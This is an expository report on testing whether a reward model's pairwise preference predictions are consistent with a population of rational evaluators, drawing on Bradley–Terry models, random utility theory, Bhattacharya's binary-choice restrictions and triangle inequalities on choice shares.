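# Testing whether a reward model's pairwise predictions could come from a population of utility-maximising evaluators

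## Reward models, choice probabilities and populations of evaluators

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts which of two outputs people would prefer. Developers of large language models fit one to human comparisons, then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. People disagree about what makes a good answer, so the prediction for a pair of responses is a probability, which one can read as the share of people who would choose the first over the second. Long before reward models existed, economists and mathematical psychologists were studying which collections of such shares could come from a population whose members differ in taste but each have consistent preferences. Bhattacharya (2019), in *The Empirical Content of Binary Choice Models*, reduced this question, for the choice of whether to buy a good, to two inequalities on how the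 share of buyers changes with price and income.

In this report, raters are the people who label comparisons, and evaluators are members of the hypothetical population whose preferences are supposed to explain the choice shares. The choice probability p(a,b) is the share of a population that would choose response a over response b, so p(b,a) = 1 − p(a,b) if there are no ties.

### From comparisons to a reward

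The standard way to use such comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe how developers start from a language model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on good answers written by people. The developers then collect comparisons, in which a rater sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. This is much easier than writing an ideal answer. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, in which the prompt asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that some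 projects have raters rank a whole slate of responses and then break each ranking into pairs.

The usual reward model is scalar: it gives each response to a prompt one number, r(a), and predicts choices from the difference between two numbers. In the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, the prediction is

p(a,b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give each response a probability of one half. A lead of log 2, about 0.69, gives the higher-reward response a probability of two thirds, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of them. Comparisons therefore cannot determine an absolute level of quality.

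To build the model, developers typically take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and attach a head that outputs a single number. They then adjust the parameters to minimise

L = −Σ log σ(r(a⁺) − r(a⁻)),

where the sum runs over all labelled comparisons, a⁺ is the response the rater chose and a⁻ the one the rater rejected. The loss is small when the chosen response already has the much higher reward and grows without limit as the model becomes confident in the wrong direction. If the head is linear, the whole exercise is a logistic regression on differences between two feature vectors (of 4,096 entries each in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, by the count of Liu and colleagues). Economists will recognise it at once. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, identifies the formula as a binary logit and the loss as its maximum-likelihood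 estimator.

For a single pair in which a share p of raters prefer a, the average loss at a reward difference d is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)), which is smallest where σ(d) = p. So if two thirds of raters prefer a, the best difference is log 2, and the model reproduces the split. Disagreement among raters becomes a problem only when the same few rewards have to fit many pairs at once.

In the last stage, developers train the language model to produce responses that score a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model they began with. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, has no separate reward model, but Rawat explains that it puts an implicit reward difference inside the same Bradley–Terry loss.

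A pairwise preference model takes both responses as input and outputs a choice probability directly, without giving each response a single score. Its form therefore doesn't require its prediction for a and c to be consistent with its predictions for a and b and for b and c. The survey by Halpern and colleagues covers one use for such probabilities, Nash learning from human feedback, which trains the language model using pairwise preferences without a scalar reward.

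### Shares, labels and predictions

The phrase "preference probability" can refer to any of three quantities, and a test of rationality can come out differently on each.

The raters' true choice probability, which nobody observes, is the share of all potential raters who would pick a if they compared it with b. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers a, and assumes that each annotator has a settled preference. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) allows each annotator's choice to vary and averages the annotators' individual probabilities.

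Developers have only labels. If n raters judge a pair, the observed fraction who prefer a given response must be a multiple of 1/n, so with one rater it is 0 or 1 whatever the true share. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments discard even this fraction by taking a majority vote on each pair and training on the winner, which treats the minority's answers as noise. A model that fits these majority labels well is no longer estimating shares.

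The trained model's predictions are different again. The model makes one for any pair, including pairs that no rater saw, so they depend on how it generalises from labelled responses to new ones, from collected prompts to new prompts, and from the raters to everyone else. Even with unlimited data, a scalar model's predictions may not match the true shares. Suppose the true shares are known for every pair and each response may take any reward. The best Bradley–Terry fit then ensures only that each response's predicted win rate against a randomly drawn competitor equals its true win rate. (This average is the response's Borda score, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule.) Every average can be right while every individual share is wrong, as an example below shows.

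For a trained model, p(a,b) must therefore mean the predicted share. Conclusions about those predictions do not apply to the raters, or vice versa, without further evidence.

### Two meanings of "random utility"

In economics, a random utility model is a probability distribution over complete rankings, here of a finite set of responses. The choice probability p(a,b) is the total probability of the rankings that put a above b. Three responses allow six rankings, and ten allow more than 3.5 million. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, call choice probabilities "RUM-rationalizable" when some population of agents with different strict rankings could have generated them.

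An equivalent description uses utilities. If U(a) is the utility that a randomly drawn evaluator gets from response a, then p(a,b) is the probability that U(a) exceeds U(b). Colonius (2020), in *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models*, credits Block and Marschak (1960) with the link between the two descriptions. Im (2024), in *Stochastic Choice Theory (Ch 1&2)*, states that for any finite set of options, a distribution over preferences and a distribution over utilities represent the same choice probabilities. Neither description requires U(a) and U(b) to be independent, and one would expect them not to be, since an evaluator who dislikes long answers will rate all of them lower.

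Machine-learning papers often use "random utility model" in a narrower sense. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018), for instance, defines it as having an independent utility draw for each alternative. In much of the alignment literature, a random utility model is one score per response plus a link function, an increasing function that turns a difference between scores into a probability. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, call these "score-based random utility models" and count Bradley–Terry as the main case in alignment. Bradley–Terry gives the same choice probabilities as adding to each reward an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, and choosing the response with the higher total, because the difference between two such draws follows a logistic distribution.

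Bradley–Terry is therefore also a random utility model in the economists' sense, because drawing the noise for every response and sorting the totals produces a ranking. Not every random utility model is a Bradley–Terry model, however. In *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, Makhijani and Ugander (2018) show that models with independent and identically distributed noise rule out majority cycles, in which most evaluators choose a over b, most choose b over c and most choose c over a. The difference between any two such noise terms is symmetric around zero, so response a beats b more than half the time exactly when a has the higher score. Majority choices must therefore follow the order of the scores, which cannot contain a cycle.

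Both halves of that condition do work. Makhijani and Ugander recall the Efron dice, four dice with unusual faces:

- A: 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0
- B: 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3
- C: 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2
- D: 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1

The dice roll independently, yet A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with probability two thirds. Independent noise can therefore produce cycles when its distribution differs between options. *Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data* (2022) makes the same observation in general form. Cycles can also occur when the noise is identically distributed but not independent, and three evaluators are enough to show this.

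### Three evaluators and a cycle

Suppose a third of the population ranks a over b over c, a third ranks b over c over a, and a third ranks c over a over b. Their choices are as follows.

| Ranking (one third each) | a or b? | b or c? | c or a? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a | b | a |
| b, c, a | b | b | c |
| c, a, b | a | c | c |
| Share | 2/3 choose a | 2/3 choose b | 2/3 choose c |

The majority's preferences form a cycle even though every evaluator here is consistent. This is Condorcet's paradox, known in voting theory since the 1780s.

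No reward reproduces all three shares under a Bradley–Terry model. The first share requires r(a) − r(b) = log 2, and the other two require r(b) − r(c) = log 2 and r(c) − r(a) = log 2. Adding the three equations gives zero on the left and 3 log 2, about 2.08, on the right. Dong and colleagues use the same shares to make this point. Changing the link function does not help, since any increasing link that gives one half at a difference of zero would need r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a). When all pairs count equally, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the three responses the same reward and predicts one half for every pair. The resulting excess loss comes up again later. This is the case mentioned above, in which the model matches each response's average win rate of one half but misses all three shares.

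The shares of two thirds come entirely from dependence between the utilities, meaning which utilities occur together in the same evaluator. Suppose each evaluator assigns 3 to a first choice, 2 to a second and 1 to a third. Across the population, a, b and c each have utility 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. If these utilities were independent, every pair would split evenly, with ties shared equally.

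The literature uses "rationalizable" for two different standards. Chang and colleagues apply it to shares that some mixture of rankings could generate. When Dong and colleagues write that no scalar reward can "rationalize" the three comparisons, they mean that no single score per response fits them. The rest of this report uses a separate term for each standard. Choice probabilities are *rationalizable by a population* if some distribution over evaluators, each with a complete and transitive ranking, reproduces them exactly. They are *fitted by a single reward* if one score per response and a fixed link function reproduce them exactly. The cyclic shares are rationalizable by a population but cannot be fitted by a single reward, so a majority cycle in a model's predictions does not prove that preferences are irrational.

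The first standard does rule out some choice probabilities. If nine tenths chose a over b, nine tenths b over c and nine tenths c over a, no population of transitive evaluators could produce those shares. Each evaluator can agree with at most two of the three choices, so the shares can add up to at most 2 (the triangle inequality). Labels can violate this inequality even when every evaluator is consistent. A majority vote on each pair in the table turns the shares of two thirds into 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 3. If instead a new rater is drawn at random for each of the three pairs and labels it once, the three labels form a cycle, in one direction or the other, with probability one third.

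### The question

A trained model's predictions p(a,b) for a finite set of responses to one prompt could come from a population of utility-maximising evaluators if there is a probability distribution over complete, transitive rankings of those responses such that, for every pair, the rankings with a above b have total weight exactly p(a,b). Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt can be tested separately. A scalar Bradley–Terry model meets this condition by construction, as the noise argument showed, but a pairwise preference model may not, so its predictions have to be checked.

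A certificate that the answer is yes would show only that some rational population could have produced the predictions, not that the raters are such a population. Raters with no preferences might flip a coin at every comparison. On three responses, each of these raters has a one-in-four chance of choosing in a circle, for example a over b, b over c and c over a. Yet their choice probabilities are all one half, the same as in a population where half the members rank a over b over c and the other half rank the three in reverse. A model that learned the coin-flippers' probabilities perfectly would therefore pass. Even when raters have settled preferences, the choice probabilities do not reveal them, because infinitely many mixtures of preferences can generate the same pairwise probabilities, as Halpern and colleagues point out in the paper on pairwise calibration.

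The certificate is still useful. A failure would mean that no mixture of consistent preferences can account for the predictions, and that a developer who trains a language model against them is optimising something other than a summary of what consistent people want. A pass would give some support for using Bhattacharya's restrictions as he intends, to predict choices and welfare in unobserved situations without first assuming a particular form for people's tastes.

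## The Slutsky-like restrictions and what they need

Bhattacharya's theorem, published in *Econometrica* in 2021, is about shoppers who each have an income y and decide whether to buy one indivisible good at a price p. (In this section, p alone is a price, while p(a,b) is still a choice probability.) A shopper who buys has the good and y − p, and one who declines keeps y. The money left over is the numeraire, something measurable that every evaluator would rather have more of.

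The function q(y, y − p) gives the share of the population that would buy if everyone had income y and faced price p. Its first argument is the money a person has left if they don't buy, and its second is the money they have left if they do. This notation makes the theorem simple because the two amounts can vary separately.

### The theorem

Let a₀ be the money that goes with declining and a₁ the money that goes with buying. Apart from two technical conditions, the shares q(a₀, a₁) are rationalizable by a population if and only if

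- q does not rise when a₀ rises and a₁ stays the same, and
- q does not fall when a₁ rises and a₀ stays the same.

The evaluators may differ in any way. An evaluator of type η gets utility W₀(a₀, η) from declining and W₁(a₁, η) from buying, where η can represent any number of traits. Bhattacharya assumes only that, for every evaluator, more money makes declining strictly better and never makes buying worse, and that exact ties have probability zero.

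The technical conditions are continuity and a pair of limits. Continuity in a₀ means that no block of evaluators switches at exactly the same amount. The limits require that, for any fixed a₁, everyone buys once a₀ is low enough and no one buys once it is high enough. Bhattacharya illustrates the limits with the decision to work, where a₀ is income from other sources. People with no other income must take a job at any positive wage, and people with some other income will not work for nothing. Bhattacharya (2021), in *Supplement to "The Empirical Content of Binary Choice Models"*, proves a version without the limits, but it requires a longer proof and continuity in both arguments.

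Economists usually write demand as a function of price and income. If q̄(p, y) is the same share in that notation, and it is smooth, the two restrictions become

∂q̄/∂p ≤ 0 and ∂q̄/∂p + ∂q̄/∂y ≤ 0.

The left inequality is the familiar condition that a higher price does not increase demand. The right one covers the case where price and income both rise by a dollar. A buyer then ends up with exactly what she would have had before, while someone who declines is a dollar richer, so the share of buyers cannot grow. If a one-dollar price increase lowers demand by 8 percentage points, a one-dollar increase in everyone's income can therefore raise it by at most 8. Richer people may buy more or less than poorer ones, since the theorem does not restrict the sign of the income effect.

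These are called "Slutsky-like" after the textbook inequality for a good that people buy in any quantity, such as petrol:

∂q*/∂p + q* · ∂q*/∂y ≤ 0,

where q* is the quantity. A driver who buys 40 litres needs about 40 dollars to make up for a price rise of a dollar a litre, which is why q* multiplies the income term. In the binary version the income term has a weight of one, whatever the share of buyers. It is tempting to read the binary pair as the textbook inequality with the quantity set first to 0 and then to 1. Bhattacharya rejects this reading, because q̄ is an average over the population, generally strictly between 0 and 1, and not any one shopper's demand.

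The binary inequalities differ in two practical ways. They are linear in q̄, so an analyst can impose them on an estimate much as one would impose monotonicity on a regression curve. They also rule out Giffen goods, whose demand rises with their price. Giffen goods are possible when people can choose how much to buy, because a consumer might want many more units at the higher price. With a single unit, a Giffen shopper would have to buy at the higher price and decline at the lower one, which means she would prefer the good with less money left over to the same good with more.

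### Building a population from the shares

Half of the proof is short. Suppose a population of evaluators who like money produced the shares. If a₀ rises by a dollar and a₁ stays the same, declining becomes better for every evaluator and buying is as good as before, so nobody switches to buying and q cannot rise. The same argument in reverse shows that q cannot fall when a₁ rises and a₀ stays the same.

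The harder half starts from shares that satisfy the restrictions and has to produce a population. Bhattacharya builds one explicitly.

1. Fix a₁ and let a₀ increase. By the restrictions and the limits, q(a₀, a₁) slides continuously from 1 down to 0. For any number v between 0 and 1 there is therefore a largest a₀ at which the share of buyers is still at least v. Call it q⁻¹(v, a₁).
2. Give each evaluator a number V, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.
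3. Let declining be worth W₀ = a₀ to every evaluator, and let buying be worth W₁ = q⁻¹(V, a₁).
4. An evaluator buys when q⁻¹(V, a₁) ≥ a₀. By the definition of q⁻¹, this happens exactly when V ≤ q(a₀, a₁). Since V is uniform, the probability of that is q(a₀, a₁), which is the share the population had to reproduce.
5. Because q does not fall as a₁ rises, neither does q⁻¹(V, a₁). So no evaluator in this population dislikes money.

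The number q⁻¹(V, a₁) is the sum that would make an evaluator just as happy to decline as to buy. V ranks evaluators from most to least keen to buy, so if 40% buy in some situation, the buyers are those with V up to 0.40.

Real tastes are more varied than a single queue allows. People differ along many dimensions, and the same person may be near the front at one income and near the back at another. Bhattacharya explains that a single queue is still enough because the shares depend only on how the highest acceptable price is distributed at each income, not on which people hold which places. The proof constructs one population that fits, and others may fit equally well.

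### Logit, probit and a model that fails

Applied economists rarely estimate q without assuming some formula. A standard choice is

q̄(p, y) = F(γ₀ + γ₁p + γ₂y),

where F is the logistic function in a logit model and the normal distribution function in a probit. For this formula the theorem comes down to two conditions on the coefficients, γ₁ ≤ 0 and γ₁ + γ₂ ≤ 0. Both are linear, so it is easy to maximise the likelihood subject to them.

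The construction can be done by hand for a logit with γ₀ = 0, γ₁ = −1 and γ₂ = 0.5. An evaluator in the middle of the queue, with V = 0.5, values buying at 2(y − p) and declining at y, so she buys whenever the price is no more than half her income. If γ₂ were 1.5 instead, γ₁ + γ₂ would be positive, and giving people a dollar that they keep only if they decline would increase predicted purchases.

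The condition on the sum is easy to overlook because a model can violate it even when its coefficients look sensible. Bhattacharya gives the example of a random-coefficient probit, in which each shopper has her own sensitivity to price and to income. The price coefficient is normal with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.1, and the income coefficient is independent of it and normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.2. More than 99.99% of shoppers dislike a higher price, and more than 99.99% buy more readily when richer. But at p = 1 and y = 1.2, the sum ∂q̄/∂p + ∂q̄/∂y is about 0.03, when it should be zero or less.

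An ordinary probit would also fail, because γ₁ + γ₂ is already 2 at the average coefficients. Anyone who checks only that each coefficient has the expected sign will miss this problem. One safe remedy is to choose a distribution for the coefficients under which γ₁ and γ₁ + γ₂ are negative for every shopper. The normal distribution cannot guarantee that, because it always gives positive values some probability.

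### Attaching bonuses to responses

The shop example can be adapted to a comparison of two responses to a prompt. Option 0 is response A with a bonus of a₀ dollars, and option 1 is response B with a bonus of a₁ dollars. A pairwise preference model takes the text and the bonuses as input and predicts the share choosing B, q(a₀, a₁). In the shop's terms, a₀ is the income and a₀ − a₁ is the price of B. The price is negative when B has the larger bonus, but this causes no difficulty. Bhattacharya mentions programmes that pay families to send their children to school, which give attendance a negative price.

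Under the theorem, the share choosing B must not rise when the bonus on A increases, or fall when the bonus on B increases.

To train such a model, a developer would need choices made with real bonuses. Each rater would see two responses, each with a sum of money attached, and take one response along with its money. The developer would draw the sums at random so that they are unrelated to the raters' tastes. But a rater who is paid to judge answers to a stranger's question has no use for either answer and will take the larger sum. The shares would then satisfy both restrictions perfectly, but the developer would learn nothing from them about the responses.

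The choice has to matter to the person making it. One way to achieve this is to let people ask their own questions and have the chosen model continue the conversation. The PRISM dataset was collected in roughly this way, though without bonuses. Each participant wrote an opening prompt, rated up to four responses, and then continued with the highest-rated model (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*).

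Suppose a model trained on bonus data makes these predictions for one pair of responses. (The numbers are invented.)

| Share choosing B | No bonus on B | $1 on B |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus on A | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| $1 on A | 0.30 | ? |

The three known cells satisfy the restrictions, since a dollar on B raises its share from 0.40 to 0.55, and a dollar on A instead lowers B's share to 0.30. Two of them also bound the missing cell, q(1,1). Bhattacharya's lower bound for an unobserved situation is the largest share among the observed situations that are no more favourable to B, meaning that A's money is at least as high and B's is no higher. Here that is q(1,0) = 0.30. The upper bound is the smallest share among the observed situations that are no less favourable to B, which is q(0,1) = 0.55. The cell q(0,0) gives neither bound, because moving from it to q(1,1) improves both options at once.

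It is worth seeing where these limits come from in terms of people. The three known shares divide the evaluators into four groups:

- 30% choose B even when only A carries a dollar.
- 45% choose A even when only B carries a dollar.
- 10% choose B when there are no bonuses but switch to A for a dollar.
- 15% choose A when there are no bonuses but switch to B for a dollar.

When both responses carry a dollar, the 30% must still choose B and the 45% must still choose A. The other 25% could choose either. If they all choose A, q(1,1) is 0.30, and if they all choose B, it is 0.55. Every value in between is also possible, so these are the sharpest bounds that rationality alone implies.

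A prediction of 0.58 fails because it would mean that adding a dollar to A, when B already has one, raised B's share from 0.55 to 0.58. No population of evaluators who all like money could produce that increase, however varied their tastes.

The test is weak enough that a prediction of 0.50 passes. That prediction would mean that adding a one-dollar bonus to both responses moved a tenth of the population from A to B, which most people would find odd. If utility were simply the value of the response plus the money, equal bonuses would cancel out and q(1,1) would have to be exactly 0.40. The theorem instead allows the value of an extra dollar to depend on which response comes with it. This matters for expensive goods, since rich and poor shoppers behave differently, but for one-dollar bonuses it mostly weakens the test.

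Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter set out this older method of counting groups of evaluators in 1990, and Bhattacharya calls it revealed stochastic preference. The number of rankings that respect the preference for money grows quickly, from six for the four packages with two bonus levels per response to 184,756 with ten levels. The restrictions require only that a ten-by-ten table rise or stay level along each row and fall or stay level down each column, which takes 180 comparisons between neighbouring cells. If the table has gaps, the developer must instead compare every two cells where one has a lower or equal bonus on A and a higher or equal bonus on B.

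The theorem describes a continuous function, and Bhattacharya's supplement shows how to extend a table with a few bonus levels to one. It fills in missing grid points with a weighted average of their bounds, interpolates between the points, and extends the surface in straight lines to a share of 1 on one side and 0 on the other. The resulting function matches every value in the table and satisfies all the conditions. So a complete table that passes row by row and column by column is rationalizable by a population.

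The bounds can also be used to value changes in money. Suppose B carries a dollar, A carries nothing, and someone withdraws the dollar. Evaluators who would have chosen A anyway need no compensation to be as well off as before, and no one needs more than a dollar. By Bhattacharya's formula, the average compensation is the area under the share q(a₀, 1) as a₀ goes from 0 to 1. The table limits that share to between 0.30 and 0.55 over the whole range, so the average is between 30 and 55 cents. This requires no assumption about the shape of anyone's utility, but three cells leave a rather wide interval.

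### What can serve as a numeraire

Ordinary preference models take only text as input, so there is no a₀ or a₁ to vary and neither restriction applies. If a model predicts that 73% would choose B over A, a population in which 73% rank B first and 27% rank A first reproduces the prediction exactly. Because this works for any percentage, a prediction about a single pair of responses can never fail the test. Text-only predictions become testable only when three or more responses are considered together.

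To use the theorem, the developer therefore needs a numeraire, something that can be added to the options. The theorem's central assumption is that *every* evaluator wants more of it, whichever option it comes with. Something that every evaluator wants less of also works, with the sign reversed. The developer must be able to vary the numeraire without changing the responses or what evaluators believe about them, since otherwise it is no longer just an addition.

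Payment comes closest to what the restrictions need, because nearly everyone prefers more money and a bonus can be attached to a response without changing its text. However, existing money data mostly record what people *say* they would pay. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one, over more than 25,000 pairs. The answers look reasonable. One labeller said they would pay 6.34 to replace a response that was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", but 0.13 to replace a chatty but adequate definition of the nuclear family.

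Such answers cannot fail the test, because if each person states one amount, the share willing to pay at least p automatically falls as p rises. Whitfill and Slocum also assume that utility is quasi-linear in money, so income does not affect the choice and the inequality involving income holds automatically too. Testing the restrictions requires observing people's choices at different bonuses. The dataset still gives a reason to want a test that assumes no particular F, because the stated amounts are more peaked and have thinner tails than the logistic distribution implied by the Bradley–Terry model.

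Other things equal, people prefer a lower **subscription price**. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, had 1,999 American users of AI assistants choose between hypothetical plans that differed in monthly price and in how the provider handled data. Zou estimates from a logit model that users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations. In Kirk and colleagues' PRISM experiment, participants also made hypothetical bids, of up to $10 for a week's subscription to each of four models. They bid 43 cents more for a model fine-tuned on their own earlier feedback than for the generic one.

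So price works, but it applies to a whole service. A test based on it would examine people's preferences between assistants and reveal little about a model that scores individual responses. Some people may also take a high price as a sign of quality, in which case changing the price would change how good they think the service is as well as what it costs.

There is evidence against using waiting time, although it looks promising because people generally dislike waiting. The best evidence comes from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous models. When a model had already answered the same prompt, the site randomly either showed a stored answer or generated a new one, which appeared as the model wrote it. The median stored answer arrived in 0.3 seconds and the median new one in 4.3. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) identified 265 texts that had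 received decisive votes in both forms. These texts won 57% of those votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters were also more likely to call the instant version superficial or incorrect.

A test that counted seconds saved as a benefit would classify these voters as irrational, but it is more likely that the delivery changed what they thought of the text or how carefully they read it. Chen and colleagues found that, among answers that appeared gradually, slower ones did not do detectably better or worse in the vote. However, each doubling of the wait made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question.

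The taste for speed is not universal either, though the theorem requires it to be. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 31 of 54 participants liked the fastest agents best.

Length is the candidate that developers can measure most easily, and on average people reward it. In the *PRISM-X* experiment, Kirk and colleagues found that each additional 100 characters in an opening response was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. But people differ in the length they want. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined the written feedback in the original PRISM data, where some participants asked for longer answers and others for shorter ones. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation,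 and the weight each person gave to length was fairly stable.

Mixed tastes of this kind make both violations and passes meaningless. Suppose someone expands response B from 200 words to 800. A tenth of the population find it thorough and switch to it, while a fifth find it tedious and switch away, so B's share drops by ten points. If length were the numeraire, this would be a violation, although every evaluator has behaved consistently. If the two fractions were swapped, B's share would rise and the test would report a pass, although a tenth of the population want less of the supposed good. Adding 600 words also makes B a different response, a problem that no survey can fix.

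**Accuracy** is the hardest to give up, because it is difficult to imagine wanting a less accurate answer. PRISM participants rated the importance of factual and informative responses at 89 out of 100 on average. But an evaluator can respond only to the accuracy she perceives. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared preferences between answers to clinical cases with separate ratings of their quality, and found that preferred answers tended to score worse on the safety-critical ratings. Kirk and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to more sycophantic responses, meaning those that flatter or agree too readily, even when length was equal. So if an increase in true accuracy lowers a response's share, the evaluators may not have noticed the improvement. A developer also cannot correct an error without rewriting the text, and accuracy has no natural unit for comparing one more correct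 fact in a recipe with one more in a diagnosis.

That leaves money, paid out for real, as the only one of these that meets the theorem's demands for individual responses.

### Scalar rewards and larger choices

For a scalar reward model that takes the bonus as input, the check becomes much simpler. Such a model gives response A with bonus a₀ the reward r(A, a₀), does the same for B, and predicts

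q(a₀, a₁) = σ(r(B, a₁) − r(A, a₀)).

Since σ is increasing, both restrictions hold if and only if neither reward ever falls as its bonus rises. The developer can check this without forming pairs, by plotting each response's reward against its bonus. The model passes automatically if it adds a positive multiple of the bonus to a reward for the text. It may fail if it receives the bonus as part of the text, because nothing in a neural network guarantees that the reward will be higher with "$10" on the page than with "$9".

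A scalar model also imposes far stronger restrictions than the theorem requires. Under the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds are additive, so the three known cells in the table determine the fourth, which must be 0.44. A population could rationalize a pairwise preference model that predicted 0.50, but no Bradley–Terry reward could reproduce its table. Bhattacharya proves more generally that, when shares are smooth and choices depend on a difference between two scores, the effect of a₁ on q divided by the effect of a₀ must be the product of one factor that depends only on a₁ and another that depends only on a₀. This ratio need not factor that way for a general population.

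With more than two options the theory becomes less tidy. Bhattacharya (2020), in *Income Effects and Rationalizability in Multinomial Choice Models*, considers people who pick one option from a larger set, each option with its own amount of money. Three conditions are together enough for rationalizability:

- An option's share rises with its own money and falls with the money on any other option.
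- For any two options, take the effect of the second's money on the first's share and divide it by the effect of the first's money on the second's share. The ratio must not depend on the money attached to any remaining option.
- Certain higher-order derivatives of the shares have the right sign, which ensures that the constructed population never contains a negative number of people.

The monotonicity condition is the natural extension of the two-option restrictions, and in its weak form every population of evaluators who like money must satisfy it. The other two conditions are sufficient but have not been shown to be necessary in general. They are part of an exact characterisation only for models that add a random term to each option's utility, and only if the condition on ratios is strengthened. A slate of responses could therefore fail to meet the full list of conditions and still come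 from a rational population.

Pairwise labels are also no longer enough, because the conditions concern the share of people who pick each response from the whole slate as the bonus on each response varies separately. Four responses with five bonus levels each make 625 combinations, and the condition on higher-order derivatives would require estimating third derivatives of the shares across them. With less data, a developer can still use monotonicity alone to bound the shares for untried combinations.

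## Restrictions on comparisons among a fixed set of responses

Without bonuses, a developer can vary only which two responses are compared. For n responses to one prompt, a pairwise preference model makes n(n − 1)/2 predictions, one per pair, and the question is whether a single population could produce them all. Totschnig, Vasishta and Vetta (2024), in *Matrix Rationalization via Partial Orders*, trace this problem to Guilbaud in 1953 and Marschak in 1960, and list a concise general solution as an open problem. But for five or fewer responses, the solution is short enough to check by hand.

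### Weighted averages of rankings

If every evaluator in a population has the same ranking, every choice probability is 0 or 1, because the ranking determines the choice on each pair. For three responses, the choice probabilities can be written as (p(a,b), p(b,c), p(c,a)). The ranking a, b, c (best first) gives (1, 1, 0), and the other five rankings give (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). No ranking gives (1, 1, 1) or (0, 0, 0), because the choices would form a cycle, with a preferred to b, b to c and c to a, or the reverse.

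A mixed population's shares are the weighted average of these lists, where each ranking's weight is the fraction of evaluators who hold it. Suppose half the evaluators rank a, b, c, another 30% rank b, c, a, and the remaining 20% rank c, b, a. Then

0.5 × (1, 1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1, 1) + 0.2 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.5, 0.8, 0.5).

The set of all such averages is the linear ordering polytope. A polytope is a solid with flat faces, in any number of dimensions, and the corners of this one are the rankings. Choice probabilities are rationalizable by a population exactly when they lie in this polytope. Block and Marschak showed that this is also the condition for them to come from random utilities without ties. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2010) gives several more equivalent descriptions.

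For three responses, the three shares define a point in a cube with sides of length 1, and the six rankings are six of its eight corners. The polytope is what remains after cutting off the other two corners, (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), with each cut passing through the three nearest rankings. The two cuts correspond to the triangle inequality and its mirror image.

### The triangle inequality

Each evaluator can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) is at most 2. The same argument for the reverse cycle shows that the sum is at least 1.

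One can also write the lower bound as

p(a,c) ≤ p(a,b) + p(b,c),

which explains the name, since it has the form of the rule that going from a to c directly is never longer than going through b. In terms of people, anyone who prefers a to c must either prefer a to b or prefer b to c, wherever b falls in the ranking.

Border (2007), in *Introductory notes on stochastic rationality*, works through the symmetric cycle, where all three shares equal the same number α. The two inequalities require α to lie between 1/3 and 2/3. To show that any such α is possible, Border writes down a population:

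- weight α − 1/3 on each of the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b
- weight 2/3 − α on each of the rankings a, c, b; b, a, c; and c, b, a

At α = 0.6, each ranking in the first group has a weight of about 27%, and each in the second about 7%. At α = 2/3, the second group's weight falls to zero, which leaves the three equally weighted rankings of Condorcet's paradox, and the shares add up to exactly 2. At α = 0.70, they add up to 2.1, and the recipe would give each ranking in the second group a weight of about −3%.

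Predicted shares can also be inconsistent with any population of utility-maximising evaluators when there is no majority cycle. Suppose a model predicts p(a,b) = 1, p(b,c) = 1 and p(a,c) = 0.7. The majority preferences rank a first, b second and c third. But if every evaluator ranks a over b and b over c, every evaluator also ranks a over c, so p(a,c) would have to be 1. The predictions violate the triangle inequality because p(c,a) = 0.3, which makes the sum p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) equal to 2.3, above the limit of 2.

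Less extreme predictions for two pairs restrict the third less. If 90% of the population choose a over b and 90% choose b over c, at most 10% disagree with each choice, so at least 80% rank a over b over c. This means p(a,c) can be anything from 0.8 to 1. A Bradley–Terry model would have to predict 0.988, because it multiplies the two odds of 9 to 1 to get 81 to 1.

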